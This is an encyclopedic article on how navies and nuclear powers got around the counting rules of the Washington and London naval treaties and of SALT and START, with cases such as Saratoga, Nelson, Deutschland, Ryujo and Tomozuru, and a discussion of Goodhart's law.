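# Evasion of counting rules in interwar naval and Cold War arms treaties

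## Counting rules and the ways around them

Most arms control treaties set a numerical limit on the weapons states hold, so they need a counting rule, which defines what counts toward the limit and how. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in the American, British, Japanese, French and Italian navies. From the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their long-range nuclear weapons through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and then the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START). New START, the last of these agreements, ended in February 2026. START I, signed in 1991 and reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, contains a typical counting rule: "Each deployed heavy bomber shall be counted as one unit." That count is the same however many weapons the bomber carries.

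Governments fear what a rival's forces could do in a war, which depends on crews, tactics, reliability and much else that a treaty cannot quantify. Negotiators therefore use something they can count, such as tonnage or bombers, as a proxy for military power. A state that wants more power than its partners meant to allow can then look for ways to gain it without raising the count.

### The vocabulary of nuclear limits

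An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies from a tube in a submarine's hull. A launcher is the silo, tube or vehicle that fires a ballistic missile. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) are several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) is a missile that a bomber fires from a distance. A heavy bomber is a bomber that a treaty treats as able to strike at intercontinental range. Throw-weight is the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can deliver.

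National technical means are the satellites, radars and listening posts of its own that a state uses to check a rival's compliance from outside. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces the first legal protection for monitoring satellites to two 1972 agreements: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

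### What a countable stand-in needs

A weapon is hard to count unless the other side can see it and tell what it is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares twenty-four weapon technologies to explain why states managed to limit some and not others. Its most telling case is long-range rockets. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and facilities as the missile force. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s ICBMs sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and SALT became possible. Other scholars credit better satellites.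 Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but argue that the rockets had also become easier to tell apart, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that dwelt on those physical differences.

A good stand-in is also hard to fake. A country cannot pass off a battleship as a cargo vessel or dig a missile silo unnoticed. Destruction must be equally hard to fake, so the procedures for removing a launcher are thorough. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress's research service, describes how crews strip out a silo's cables, cut its power, blow it up and fill the hole with dirt. For a submarine, they may cut away the section that holds the missile tubes and weld the remaining parts together.

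Finally, the stand-in a treaty counts should track what the parties fear. Silos do this poorly, because a count of launchers doesn't reflect differences in throw-weight. According to Lowenthal's study, Soviet ICBMs in 1982 had a combined throw-weight of almost 10 million pounds, compared with about 2.2 million for American ones.

The quantities that best track the danger, such as warheads and throw-weight, tend to be the hardest to monitor. Satellites can photograph a silo, but Lowenthal notes that only physical inspection can establish how many warheads the missile inside carries. Throw-weight is harder still. Analysts have to follow a test flight from launch to reentry, intercept the missile's radio signals and calculate from them, and the Soviet Union encoded some of those signals. Lowenthal concludes that the SALT I limits fell on launchers partly because the parties could monitor them.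 Ivan Oelrich, who did technical analysis on missile defence during the START negotiations, wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *New START and Missile Defense* (2010) that the older treaties claimed to limit warheads but actually limited "a surrogate for a surrogate for warheads", because silos stood in for missiles, and missiles, multiplied by a fixed number, stood in for warheads.

### Four routes around a count

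A simple equation helps to sort what states have done about such rules. Let N be the number of counted units that a state really holds, k the capability that each unit provides on average, and U the capability it has in classes of weapon that the treaty does not count. Then

total capability = N × k + U.

The equation is only a bookkeeping device, since nobody has a common scale for adding a cruiser to a submarine, and a second hundred missiles may be worth less than the first. But a treaty that limits only the recorded value of N leaves four ways to raise the total.

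A state can misreport the quantity that a treaty limits. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in the journal *Proceedings* in 1991 that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons each. When the limit was in tons, each of these ships added uncounted tonnage to the fleet. The extra weight allowed for more weapons, armour or fuel, although Hoffman found no sign that it decided any battle.

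A counting rule can produce too low a total even when every declaration is accurate. The naval treaties used standard displacement, which leaves out a ship's fuel. New START counted each bomber as a single warhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) calculated that, for the forces of the day, this rule would leave out about 450 of some 2,100 deployed American strategic warheads and about 860 of some 2,600 Russian ones, or about 1,310 in all.

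A state can increase the number of warheads on each launcher. In 1982 the American force included 550 Minuteman III ICBMs, which reportedly carried at most three warheads each, although the United States had tested the missile with seven. Lowenthal calculates that the 550 missiles would carry 1,650 warheads at three apiece and 3,850 at seven. Under a limit on launchers, they would count as 550 in either case.

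It can also raise U. The 1922 treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and countries immediately began racing to build smaller warships. According to Hoffman, by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000.

Whether an act falsifies N or raises k depends on the unit the treaty counts. Japan's 3,000 hidden tons make N false if the treaty counts tons, but if it counts ships, N is correct and k has gone up.

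As an example, a treaty allows 100 units, with k = 1 and U = 0 at the start. A state declares 100 units but holds 120, improves each unit by 15%, and builds 20 units' worth of capability in a class the treaty does not count.

| Step | N | k | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds what the treaty allows | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| Holds 120, declares 100 | 120 | 1.00 | 0 | 120 |
| Raises k by 15% | 120 | 1.15 | 0 | 138 |
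| Adds 20 outside the count | 120 | 1.15 | 20 | 158 |

Each step is modest, but together they add 58% to what the treaty was meant to permit. Taken separately from the starting position, the steps would add 20%, 15% and 20%, a total of 55%. The other 3 points arise because the hidden units are also improved. The total would still be 158 if the state declared everything honestly but the rule counted only 100 of its 120 units.

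### False declaration and lawful avoidance

That last variation involves a legal distinction that the equation does not capture, between false declaration and lawful avoidance. A state makes a false declaration when it knowingly underreports a counted quantity. It lawfully avoids a rule when it follows the letter of the rule but still gains what the rule was meant to limit. Underreporting N is therefore a false declaration, while using a rule that undercounts N is lawful, as is raising k or U if the treaty does not restrict them. Where a treaty does cap k, as the Washington treaty did by limiting a cruiser to 10,000 tons, a state that secretly exceeds the cap and reports a smaller figure is making a false declaration.

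The remedy for false declaration is better checking. Lowenthal explains that specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting the data, from verification, which is judging what the data mean and what to do about them. Specialists speak of levels of confidence and avoid the word "verifiability", because it implies a certainty that no one can reach. Treaties with lower limits require more confidence, because the same number of hidden weapons matters more in a smaller force. Twenty hidden missiles are 2% of a force of 1,000 but 20% of a force of 100. Checking can also expose the inspected state's other military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a shipyard, where an inspector who comes to measure battleships may learn a good deal about every other vessel in the yard.

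Inspection does nothing to prevent lawful avoidance. If a treaty limits only launchers, inspectors who open every silo and find seven warheads where they expected three have still confirmed that the state is in compliance. Only a better rule helps, such as one that counts warheads or includes the class that the old rule left out. The same distinction between violation and lawful avoidance appears in proposals to limit the computing power used to train AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a hidden data centre as a problem of detection, and more efficient training methods as a change in how much capability the counted computing power yields.

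The two remedies are hard to separate in practice. Lowenthal's main finding was that each change in the "units of account", from launchers to missiles, warheads and throw-weight, brings new monitoring requirements. A rule that closes a legal loophole may therefore make it easier to lie, because the new unit is harder to observe than the old one.

### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to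 collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, about audits of British universities.

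The original wording of Goodhart's law is fairly narrow and covers only relationships that were real before anyone used them for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that spurious correlations are a separate problem, and that the regularities Goodhart meant depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The law states that these regularities tend to break down, but not how fast or how far. It does not require anyone to cheat, or imply that having a target is worse than having none. Strathern's version is more sweeping and omits the words "tend to".

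It also leaves open why the relationship fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. First, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Second, extreme values can lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Third, the regulator's own intervention can break the link between measure and goal. Fourth, another party with different aims can break the link on purpose. They call this last mechanism adversarial, and it covers most of what states have done to counting rules. Goodhart adds that regulators who have set a target want to show success, and may go easy on manipulation they have noticed. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty may be tempted to do the same.

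Later mathematical work supports the narrow reading. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the gap between them. They examine how the average G changes when only cases with M above a threshold are kept and that threshold rises. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve and G varies more than ξ, the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero, but average G keeps rising. With a variance of 4 for G, 1 for ξ and no link between the two, average G grows by about 0.8 for each unit added to an already high threshold. They call this outcome benign. If extreme gaps are common and large gaps go with small values of G, average G falls toward its minimum as the threshold rises, which is the strong form of the law. Whether a target does harm therefore depends on how the gap is distributed and how it relates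 to the goal. However, Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that their model contains no opponent. A state under a treaty wants a low count and a high capability, so it works to widen the gap.

A measure can still work when people try to manipulate it, if its designer knows how much effort manipulation takes. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart 2023) models a statistician who publishes a formula that scores people on reported data, which they can inflate with some effort. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how much inflation would be worthwhile, assumes that everyone will inflate by that amount, and adjusts the formula to cancel it. The scores are then as accurate as if the data were honest. Treaty drafters can do something similar by assuming that every missile carries as many warheads as its owner has ever tested on it. But people in the model still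 put effort into inflating their data even though they gain nothing from it, because anyone who stopped would score too low. Lowenthal foresaw a comparable waste in 1982, since an owner whose missiles are each counted at their tested maximum has a reason to load them to that maximum.

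## The Washington treaty's definition of a ship's tonnage

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington. He proposed that Britain, Japan and the United States stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years and scrap many that they already had. The plan required a way to compare fleets. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes said that American naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of "the relative strength of navies". Each navy's allowance of cruisers, destroyers and submarines would be proportional to its capital-ship tonnage.

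American admirals accepted the measure but wanted far higher totals. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* describes how the board, which advised the US Navy on policy, proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the American and British battle fleets and 600,000 for the Japanese, but Hughes overruled it.

Hughes's plan set no limit on naval aircraft because navies could easily adapt some commercial types. A similar problem caused the 1964 rocket talks to fail. Even for battleships, tonnage was an imperfect measure of strength. In December 1921 the provisional totals gave Britain 582,050 tons and the United States 525,850. The news cable *Capital Ships*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that the two totals were treated as equal in value because the British ships were less modern. The negotiators dealt with this by bargaining over individual ships and naming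 in the treaty those that each navy could keep.

### The limits

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these ceilings, in tons of standard displacement:

| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

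The capital-ship totals applied to the fleets that would exist once new ships had replaced old ones. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches in calibre. Carriers could weigh up to 27,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total. For other warships, chiefly cruisers, the limits were 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. In the earlier equation, the totals capped N, while the limits on size and guns restrained k.

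The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hughes had proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan to 270,000, with separate totals for submarines. But Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, more than the Americans or Japanese would accept, and France opposed a British attempt to ban submarines. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the powers dropped both sets of totals and based the size limit for cruisers on Britain's existing Hawkins class.

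The treaty also classified any new warship above 10,000 tons, or with guns above 8 inches, as a capital ship unless it was a carrier. A ship of 10,000 tons or less did not meet the definition of a carrier even if it carried only aircraft, so it did not count toward the total tonnage allowed for carriers. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred these small carriers from mounting guns above 6.1 inches.

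### What counts as a ship's weight

A floating ship pushes aside a weight of water equal to its own, so its displacement is its weight. That weight changes as the crew burns fuel and takes on stores, so the powers had to agree on the condition in which to measure it.

One option was to count a fixed fraction of a ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. Naval Gazing explains that the United States objected because its ships needed the range to operate across the Pacific, whereas Italy could build for short voyages in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, American designers would have to give up guns or armour to stay under the limit. Britain had distant colonies to defend, so it had the same interest in leaving fuel out. The Evening Post reported in *Technical Problems* (1922) that a committee of naval experts had agreed on a "standard ton" by 4 January 1922.

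The definition, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), starts from a ship that is "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". "Complete" means that a navy cannot weigh a ship before the yard has fitted its turrets or armour. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, told Parliament that "fully manned" refers to a wartime crew (Hansard, 1931). "Engined" means that the machinery counts. The water already in the boilers also seems to count, since the only water the text excludes is the reserve supply.

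The ship must also carry its armament and ammunition, food and fresh water for the crew, and any stores "intended to be carried in war". Those stores depend on each navy's own plans, and the treaty does not fix the number of shells per gun. The Admiralty admitted in the same parliamentary answers that it did not know whether other navies counted the same number of rounds, or the same weight for each. Two navies could therefore apply the definition honestly to identical ships and get different figures. A 16-inch shell weighs roughly a ton, so counting 20 fewer shells for each of nine guns would lower a battleship's tonnage by about 180 tons.

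Finally, the definition leaves out fuel and reserve feed water, the spare water a steamship carries to top up its boilers. A ship needs more of both on a longer voyage. Naval Gazing notes that a long-range ship would still be somewhat weaker than a short-range rival of the same treaty tonnage, presumably because the larger hull needed to hold the fuel counts toward the tonnage. No ship went to sea in the standard condition, with its magazines full and its fuel tanks empty, so every navy had to calculate its ships' standard tonnage.

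The treaty fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg), but ships already complete in 1922 kept the ratings their own navies had given them. In Hansard (1929), the member of Parliament Sir Cyril Cobb observed that the treaty's new method of measurement would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships. A navy that replaced an old battleship with a new one of the same recorded tonnage could therefore get a heavier ship.

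### Standard and full-load weight

The British battleship Nelson, completed in 1927, shows roughly how much weight the definition left out. *NELSON battleships*, on the reference site Fighting Ships of the World, lists a standard displacement of 33,313 tons and 3,805 tons of fuel oil. At full load the ship displaced about 37,780 tons. That is 4,467 tons, or 13%, more than the standard figure, and oil accounts for 85% of the difference.

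The gap was wider in the American carrier Saratoga, built with the Pacific in mind. It displaced about 36,000 tons standard and 43,055 tons at deep load, a difference of nearly 20%. The crew had to keep almost 1,300 tons of oil in the port tanks to balance the heavy guns and superstructure on the starboard side. Because this oil was fuel, it did not count toward the limit, though solid ballast presumably would have.

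### The 3,000-ton allowance

The ten-year halt in construction meant navies would keep old battleships while aircraft and submarines improved. The treaty therefore allowed a navy to add up to 3,000 tons to each "retained" ship for defence against air and submarine attack. The weight could go into bulges, which are compartments along the hull that absorb a torpedo's explosion, or into thicker deck armour. The navy could not alter the side armour or the main guns' calibre, number or general type of mounting, although France, Italy and one British ship, Renown, had exemptions.

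This allowance depended on the armour's purpose, which is hard to separate from its effect. A deck that stops a bomb also helps against a shell that falls steeply at long range, and Naval Gazing suggests that the delegates overlooked this benefit. Navies also disagreed about whether the clause forbade raising the guns' maximum elevation to increase their range. The United States at first held that it did, but later adopted the British view that it did not.

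The United States made the boldest use of the allowance. The treaty let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the United States chose the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* describes a preliminary design from February 1922 that came to 38,830 tons by the "normal" measure and exactly 33,000 under the treaty definition. But the actual ships needed about 36,000 tons. Halving engine power would have saved the excess weight, but the navy's designers refused to accept the loss of about seven knots of speed.

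The United States instead claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for both ships. One argument for this reading is that the hulls already existed and converting them was a kind of reconstruction. But the clause covers "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", which suggests finished vessels that a navy later improves. The separate article on conversions also sets a limit of 33,000 tons without mentioning any addition. According to Naval Gazing, no effective carrier was possible on that hull at 33,000 tons, and the United States then turned to the allowance. The excess therefore did not come simply from adding protection to a 33,000-ton ship.

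No other party challenged the claim. The navy listed the two ships at 33,000 tons each, with an asterisk, for almost their whole careers. *Carrier Evolution IV* records that together they used 66,000 tons of the American carrier total and left 69,000 for later ships. At their true combined weight of 72,000 tons, they would have left 63,000. The recorded tonnage was therefore 6,000 tons too low, or about 4% of the American total. The avoidance was strained but lawful, and the asterisk distinguishes it from a false declaration because the navy had a stated legal argument for leaving the weight out.

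### Water in Nelson and Rodney

As part of the bargain over which ships to keep, Britain won the right to build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, which became Nelson and Rodney. To stay within the limit, the designers put all three main turrets ahead of the bridge, which shortened the stretch of hull that needed heavy armour. They also used aluminium fittings and replaced teak decking with lighter fir. The ships came out at 33,313 and 33,730 tons, together almost 3,000 tons below what the treaty allowed.

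Those figures did not include the water in the ships' torpedo defences, which the British did not count as part of standard displacement. Each side of the hull had an empty outer compartment, an inner one that the crew could fill with water, and a thick steel bulkhead behind them. The designers expected this system to withstand 750 pounds of TNT. In a reply to a reader, Naval Gazing describes the general method as keeping the water out of these spaces most of the time "so you don't have to count it".

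The weight of the water is uncertain. Fighting Ships of the World lists Nelson at 41,250 tons with its "buoyancy spaces filled", about 3,470 more than the usual full-load figure. If most of the difference was protective water, counting it would have brought the ship to roughly 36,800 tons, well over the limit. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sources and the buoyancy spaces may have included other compartments.

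The treaty's wording supports either side. A critic could argue that the water is equipment "intended to be carried in war" because the crew would fill the compartments in wartime. The British could answer that sea water is neither equipment nor a store, and that a crew can pump it in or out at will. The London treaty of 1936 did not settle the matter. Its text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, excludes "ballast water of any kind" from a submarine's standard displacement, but for surface ships it again excludes only fuel and reserve feed water.

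### Reporting without inspection

Each government calculated its own figures and sent them to the others. When it laid the keel of a new capital ship or carrier, it had to report the date, the ship's standard displacement, its length at the waterline, its greatest width at or below the waterline, and its average draught (the depth of the hull below the surface). It reported the displacement and dimensions again when the ship was complete.

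The dimensions allowed a rough check. A long ton of sea water takes up about 35 cubic feet, so

displacement in tons = length × width × draught × C ÷ 35,

with the dimensions in feet. C is the share of a rectangular box of those dimensions that the underwater hull fills. For a hull 660 feet long and 106 feet wide with a draught of 30 feet, roughly the size of Nelson, the formula gives about 33,000 tons if C is 0.55 and 36,000 if C is 0.60. The first figure is legal and the second is not, yet governments did not have to report C or hand over the drawings that would reveal it. An understated draught would also mislead a rival, since each extra foot adds at least 1,100 tons to a hull of this size.

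Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could report a false draught to hide perhaps 30% excess weight without it becoming obvious. That seems high for a battleship, because the reported draught would have to be wrong by several feet. A few thousand tons would be much easier to conceal.

The final treaty required governments to report the tonnage of only capital ships and carriers, though Hughes's original plan had also included cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A government therefore had to keep each of its cruisers under 10,000 tons but did not have to tell the other signatories what the ship weighed. If one of its shipyards built a cruiser for a country outside the treaty, however, the government did have to report that ship's displacement and dimensions.

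The treaty gave no party the right to board, measure or weigh another's ships, and it created no body to rule on disputed readings, such as the American use of the 3,000-ton allowance. A party could call a conference if it believed changed circumstances had affected its security, and the United States was to convene one after eight years to consider technical developments. Any amendment, however, needed mutual agreement.

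The rules for scrapping were much stricter. A navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each condemned ship unfit for war by removing or destroying its guns, ammunition, torpedo tubes and radio, and either its side armour and conning tower or its engines. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. Other navies could see from a distance whether a battleship had lost its turrets, but not whether a new cruiser weighed 10,000 tons or 12,000.

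## Warships designed to the limit or just outside it

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no total for the class, so building a smaller one saved money but brought no other advantage. A navy that stopped at 7,000 tons could not use the other 3,000 on a different ship, and its cruiser would be weaker than one a rival built to the limit. Most cruisers of the First World War had displaced between about 4,000 and 7,500 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Within a few years of 1922, all five signatories were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns.

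By 1930 the 10,000-ton maximum had become the normal size for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. That year's London treaty allowed the United States 18 of them totaling 180,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 tons each. Britain was allowed 15 totaling about 147,000 tons, an average of about 9,800 each. Japan's total of 108,400 tons for 12 ships matches eight at 10,000 tons and four older ones at 7,100.

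Battleships followed the same pattern. In August 1934 the naval journalist Archibald Hurd, in *Bankrupts and Battleships*, noted that the Americans intended to build ships of 35,000 tons, the treaty maximum, and predicted that other powers would "certainly not lay down anything of smaller size". Britain had argued unsuccessfully for a limit of 25,000 tons.

### Dividing up 10,000 tons

A designer working under a fixed limit has to divide the weight among competing uses:

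standard displacement = hull + machinery + armour + guns and ammunition + crew, stores and equipment.

Speed adds a lot of weight because the engine power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and more steeply near the top of its range. By the cube rule, going 10% faster takes a third more power. Armour is heavy too. A square foot of steel an inch thick weighs about 41 pounds, so a belt 300 feet long and 12 feet deep on both sides of a ship weighs about 130 tons for each inch of thickness. Five inches would weigh about 650 tons, not counting armour for the deck or turrets. Extra range used up much less of the treaty limit because fuel did not count towards it.

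Three of the first treaty cruisers divided the weight differently:

| | Kent (Britain) | Duquesne (France) | Pensacola (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement, tons | about 9,800 | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| 8-inch guns | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Engine power, horsepower | 80,000 | 120,000 | 107,000 |
| Speed, knots | 31.5 | 33.75 | 32.5 |

Duquesne had about 50% more power than Kent and was about 7% faster. In exchange, it gave up nearly all armour, with plates little more than an inch thick around its most vulnerable spaces. Kent had up to 4 inches of armour beside the magazines but only about an inch over its engines. Pensacola's side armour was 2.5 to 4 inches thick, and the ship could steam about 10,000 nautical miles at 15 knots, more than twice as far as Duquesne. None of the three had armour that could reliably stop an 8-inch shell.

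Pensacola came out about 900 tons under the 10,000-ton limit because its designers saved more weight than they expected. From the navy's point of view this was a mistake, since the spare tons could have gone into thicker armour. Later American cruisers used more of the allowance, and the New Orleans class of the early 1930s came close to the limit, with nine guns and an armour belt up to 5 inches thick.

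The London treaty stopped the race in 8-inch cruisers by limiting their number, but this moved the competition to cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. The treaty limited the total tonnage of these ships, not their number, and each could still displace up to 10,000 tons. The United States then built the Brooklyn class, large cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns, partly in answer to Japan's Mogami class, which also carried fifteen guns.

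### Germany's Deutschland class

Germany was outside the Washington system. The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed in 1919, let Germany keep six old battleships and replace each one after twenty years with a ship of no more than 10,000 tons. The treaty did not fix the calibre of the new ships' guns, although an Allied control commission had some authority over armament. The Allies assumed that such a small battleship could only be a slow coastal defence ship.

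German designers considered an early design with four 38 cm guns, heavy armour and a speed of 22 knots, and another for a 32-knot cruiser with eight guns of about 8 inches. The navy chose a compromise with six 28 cm (11-inch) guns, partly because it feared that the 30 cm guns in several later designs would provoke the Allies. It ordered the first ship, Deutschland, in 1928 and built two more, Admiral Scheer and Admiral Graf Spee.

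Welding and diesel engines made the compromise possible. The builders welded more than 90% of the hull instead of riveting it as other yards did, which saved about 15% of the hull's weight. The diesel engines were lighter than the alternatives and burned little fuel. Deutschland could cover 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. But its designers settled for a top speed of about 26 knots, well below that of a treaty cruiser, and side armour only 80 mm (3.1 inches) thick.

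The result fitted none of the categories that other navies used. Each 28 cm (11-inch) shell weighed 300 kg, about two and a half times as much as an 8-inch shell, so six guns fired nearly twice the weight of Kent's eight. Most battleships were strong enough to defeat a Deutschland but too slow to catch it, while cruisers were fast enough but outgunned. Only a handful of battlecruisers, in the British and Japanese navies, were both faster and stronger. If a Washington signatory had copied the design, the 11-inch guns would have made each copy a capital ship, which would have counted against the signatory's capital ship tonnage.

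Deutschland was also slightly too heavy, with a standard displacement of about 10,600 tons, 6% over the limit. The third ship of its class reached 12,340 tons, although Germany declared all three at 10,000. Deutschland's excess mattered little to Germany's rivals, because a ship of exactly 10,000 tons, with a little less armour or fuel space, would have posed much the same problem.

Germany offered to stop building if the Washington powers admitted it to their treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused to revise Versailles. France, which had not yet laid down any battleships under the Washington treaty, then began Dunkerque, a ship of 26,500 tons and 30 knots, and Italy replied with one of 35,000 tons. Hurd blamed the German ships for this sequence because they had upset the assumption in Paris and Rome that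 submarines and aircraft had made battleships obsolete. He also thought prestige explained much of Italy's response. Both countries were within their rights because the London treaty, though it extended the halt in battleship construction to the end of 1936, let them use the replacement tonnage they could have laid down in 1927 and 1929.

The ships were less formidable in battle than their specifications suggested. In December 1939, when the rival battleships were already afloat, Graf Spee fought three British cruisers with smaller guns off the River Plate. It damaged the cruisers but was damaged itself, and false British reports of reinforcements led its captain to scuttle it.

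### Carriers below 10,000 tons

Hall (1982) concludes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the breakdown of the naval treaties exposed the weakness of limits that were not comprehensive, either geographically or technically. Germany's position was a geographical gap, and the exclusion of small aircraft carriers from the Washington totals was a technical one.

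Japan planned the carrier Ryujo at about 8,000 tons so that the ship would not count toward its carrier total. This was an attempt to raise U in the earlier equation. To save weight, the designers gave the ship a light hull with no armour except some plating beside the machinery and magazines. The original plan had a single hangar.

The shipyard laid Ryujo's keel in November 1929. Five months later, the signatories of the London treaty ended the exemption for small carriers. The treaty text on NavWeaps redefines a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft. The new definition applied to the Washington treaty's existing totals, so small carriers now counted towards the same limits as large ones. Japan was already building Ryujo, but the ship's small size no longer brought any benefit under the treaties.

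Before Ryujo's launch in 1931, the navy doubled the number of aircraft it had to hold, to 48. Designers stacked a second hangar on the first, which raised the sides amidships from 4.6 to 14.9 metres above the water on a narrow hull. Ryujo was barely stable in rough seas and could operate only 37 of its aircraft at once. The warship reference site Navypedia puts its real displacement near 10,000 tons, against the 8,000 that Japan declared. If that is right, the ship began as lawful avoidance of the treaty limits, but its declared tonnage ended up false. A year after Ryujo entered service, the navy sent it back to the yard to widen the hull with bulges and add 1,200 tons of ballast.

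The London treaty also limited submarines, which the Washington treaty had left almost unrestricted. France had already launched one of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns, the same calibre as a treaty cruiser's. The London treaty let France keep it but set a general limit of 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, though each navy could have up to three larger boats.

It also extended the reporting rules, requiring governments to report the displacement, dimensions and largest gun of each new cruiser, destroyer and submarine within a month of laying its keel, and again on completion. The new definition of a carrier covered only ships built exclusively for aircraft, which still left some room for avoidance because a cruiser with a flight deck counted as a cruiser.

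### The 600-ton exemption

Navies need many small craft for patrols and harbour work, and counting them all would have been a nuisance, so the London treaty exempted some ships from its limits and reporting rules. A warship between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt only if it had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, at most four guns above 3 inches and a design speed of no more than 20 knots. These conditions prevented ships that could do a destroyer's work from being exempt. Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt without conditions, and Italy, Japan, France and Britain all built small warships to take advantage of this.

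Japan went furthest. It was allowed a total of 105,500 tons of destroyers, and its naval staff wanted two new types, of 1,400 and 1,000 tons. According to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese engineering case study, the navy cancelled the smaller type because it would have used too much of the total. Instead, it ordered the Chidori class of torpedo boats to do the work of second-class destroyers in waters near Japan.

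The staff asked for three 12.7 cm guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots on 600 tons. The designers used light alloys and welding, and cut the weight of the engines. Navypedia's *Tomozuru torpedo boats* gives the finished boats' displacement as about 535 tons, of which armament made up 22.7%, or about 120 tons. Much of that weight sat high in the ship because the main guns were in the same kind of turret that destroyers carried.

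A floating ship resists capsizing because its buoyancy pushes upward on the side that dips into the water. For small angles,

righting moment = displacement × GM × sin(angle of heel).

GM, the metacentric height, is the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to a point fixed by the shape of the hull. Raising the centre of gravity by 30 cm shortens GM by the same amount, so a ship designed with a GM of 90 cm would lose a third of its resistance to rolling.

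The yard at Maizuru weighed Chidori, the first boat, after its launch in April 1933 and found it 30 tons overweight, with a centre of gravity 30 cm higher than planned. The yard warned headquarters that the boat was not stable enough. On trials that autumn, Chidori rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the sharper turns. The yard then fitted bulges to the hull. The navy accepted the boat after it rolled only 20 degrees in a sharp turn and got through tests in a wind of 15 metres per second.

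Tomozuru, built with the same bulges, entered service on 24 February 1934. At 1:00 a.m. on 12 March it left harbour near Sasebo with two sister boats to practise attacks on a cruiser. The weather worsened, and the commander ended the exercise at 3:25. On the way back, Tomozuru's signal lamp went dark at 4:12. Searchers found the boat floating upside down that afternoon. Rescuers towed it to port and drained it in dock. The accident killed 100 men, and 16 survived.

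The waves came from behind at an angle, and their rhythm nearly matched the boat's natural roll. Tomozuru was also low on fuel and water, which sit at the bottom of a ship, but carried all its torpedoes. The Failure Knowledge Database reports that the boat probably could not have recovered from a heel of 50 degrees in this condition. It blames the officers who demanded so many weapons and the designers who agreed to fit them. The trials had also been falsely reassuring, because the navy had tested Chidori in a safer state of loading.

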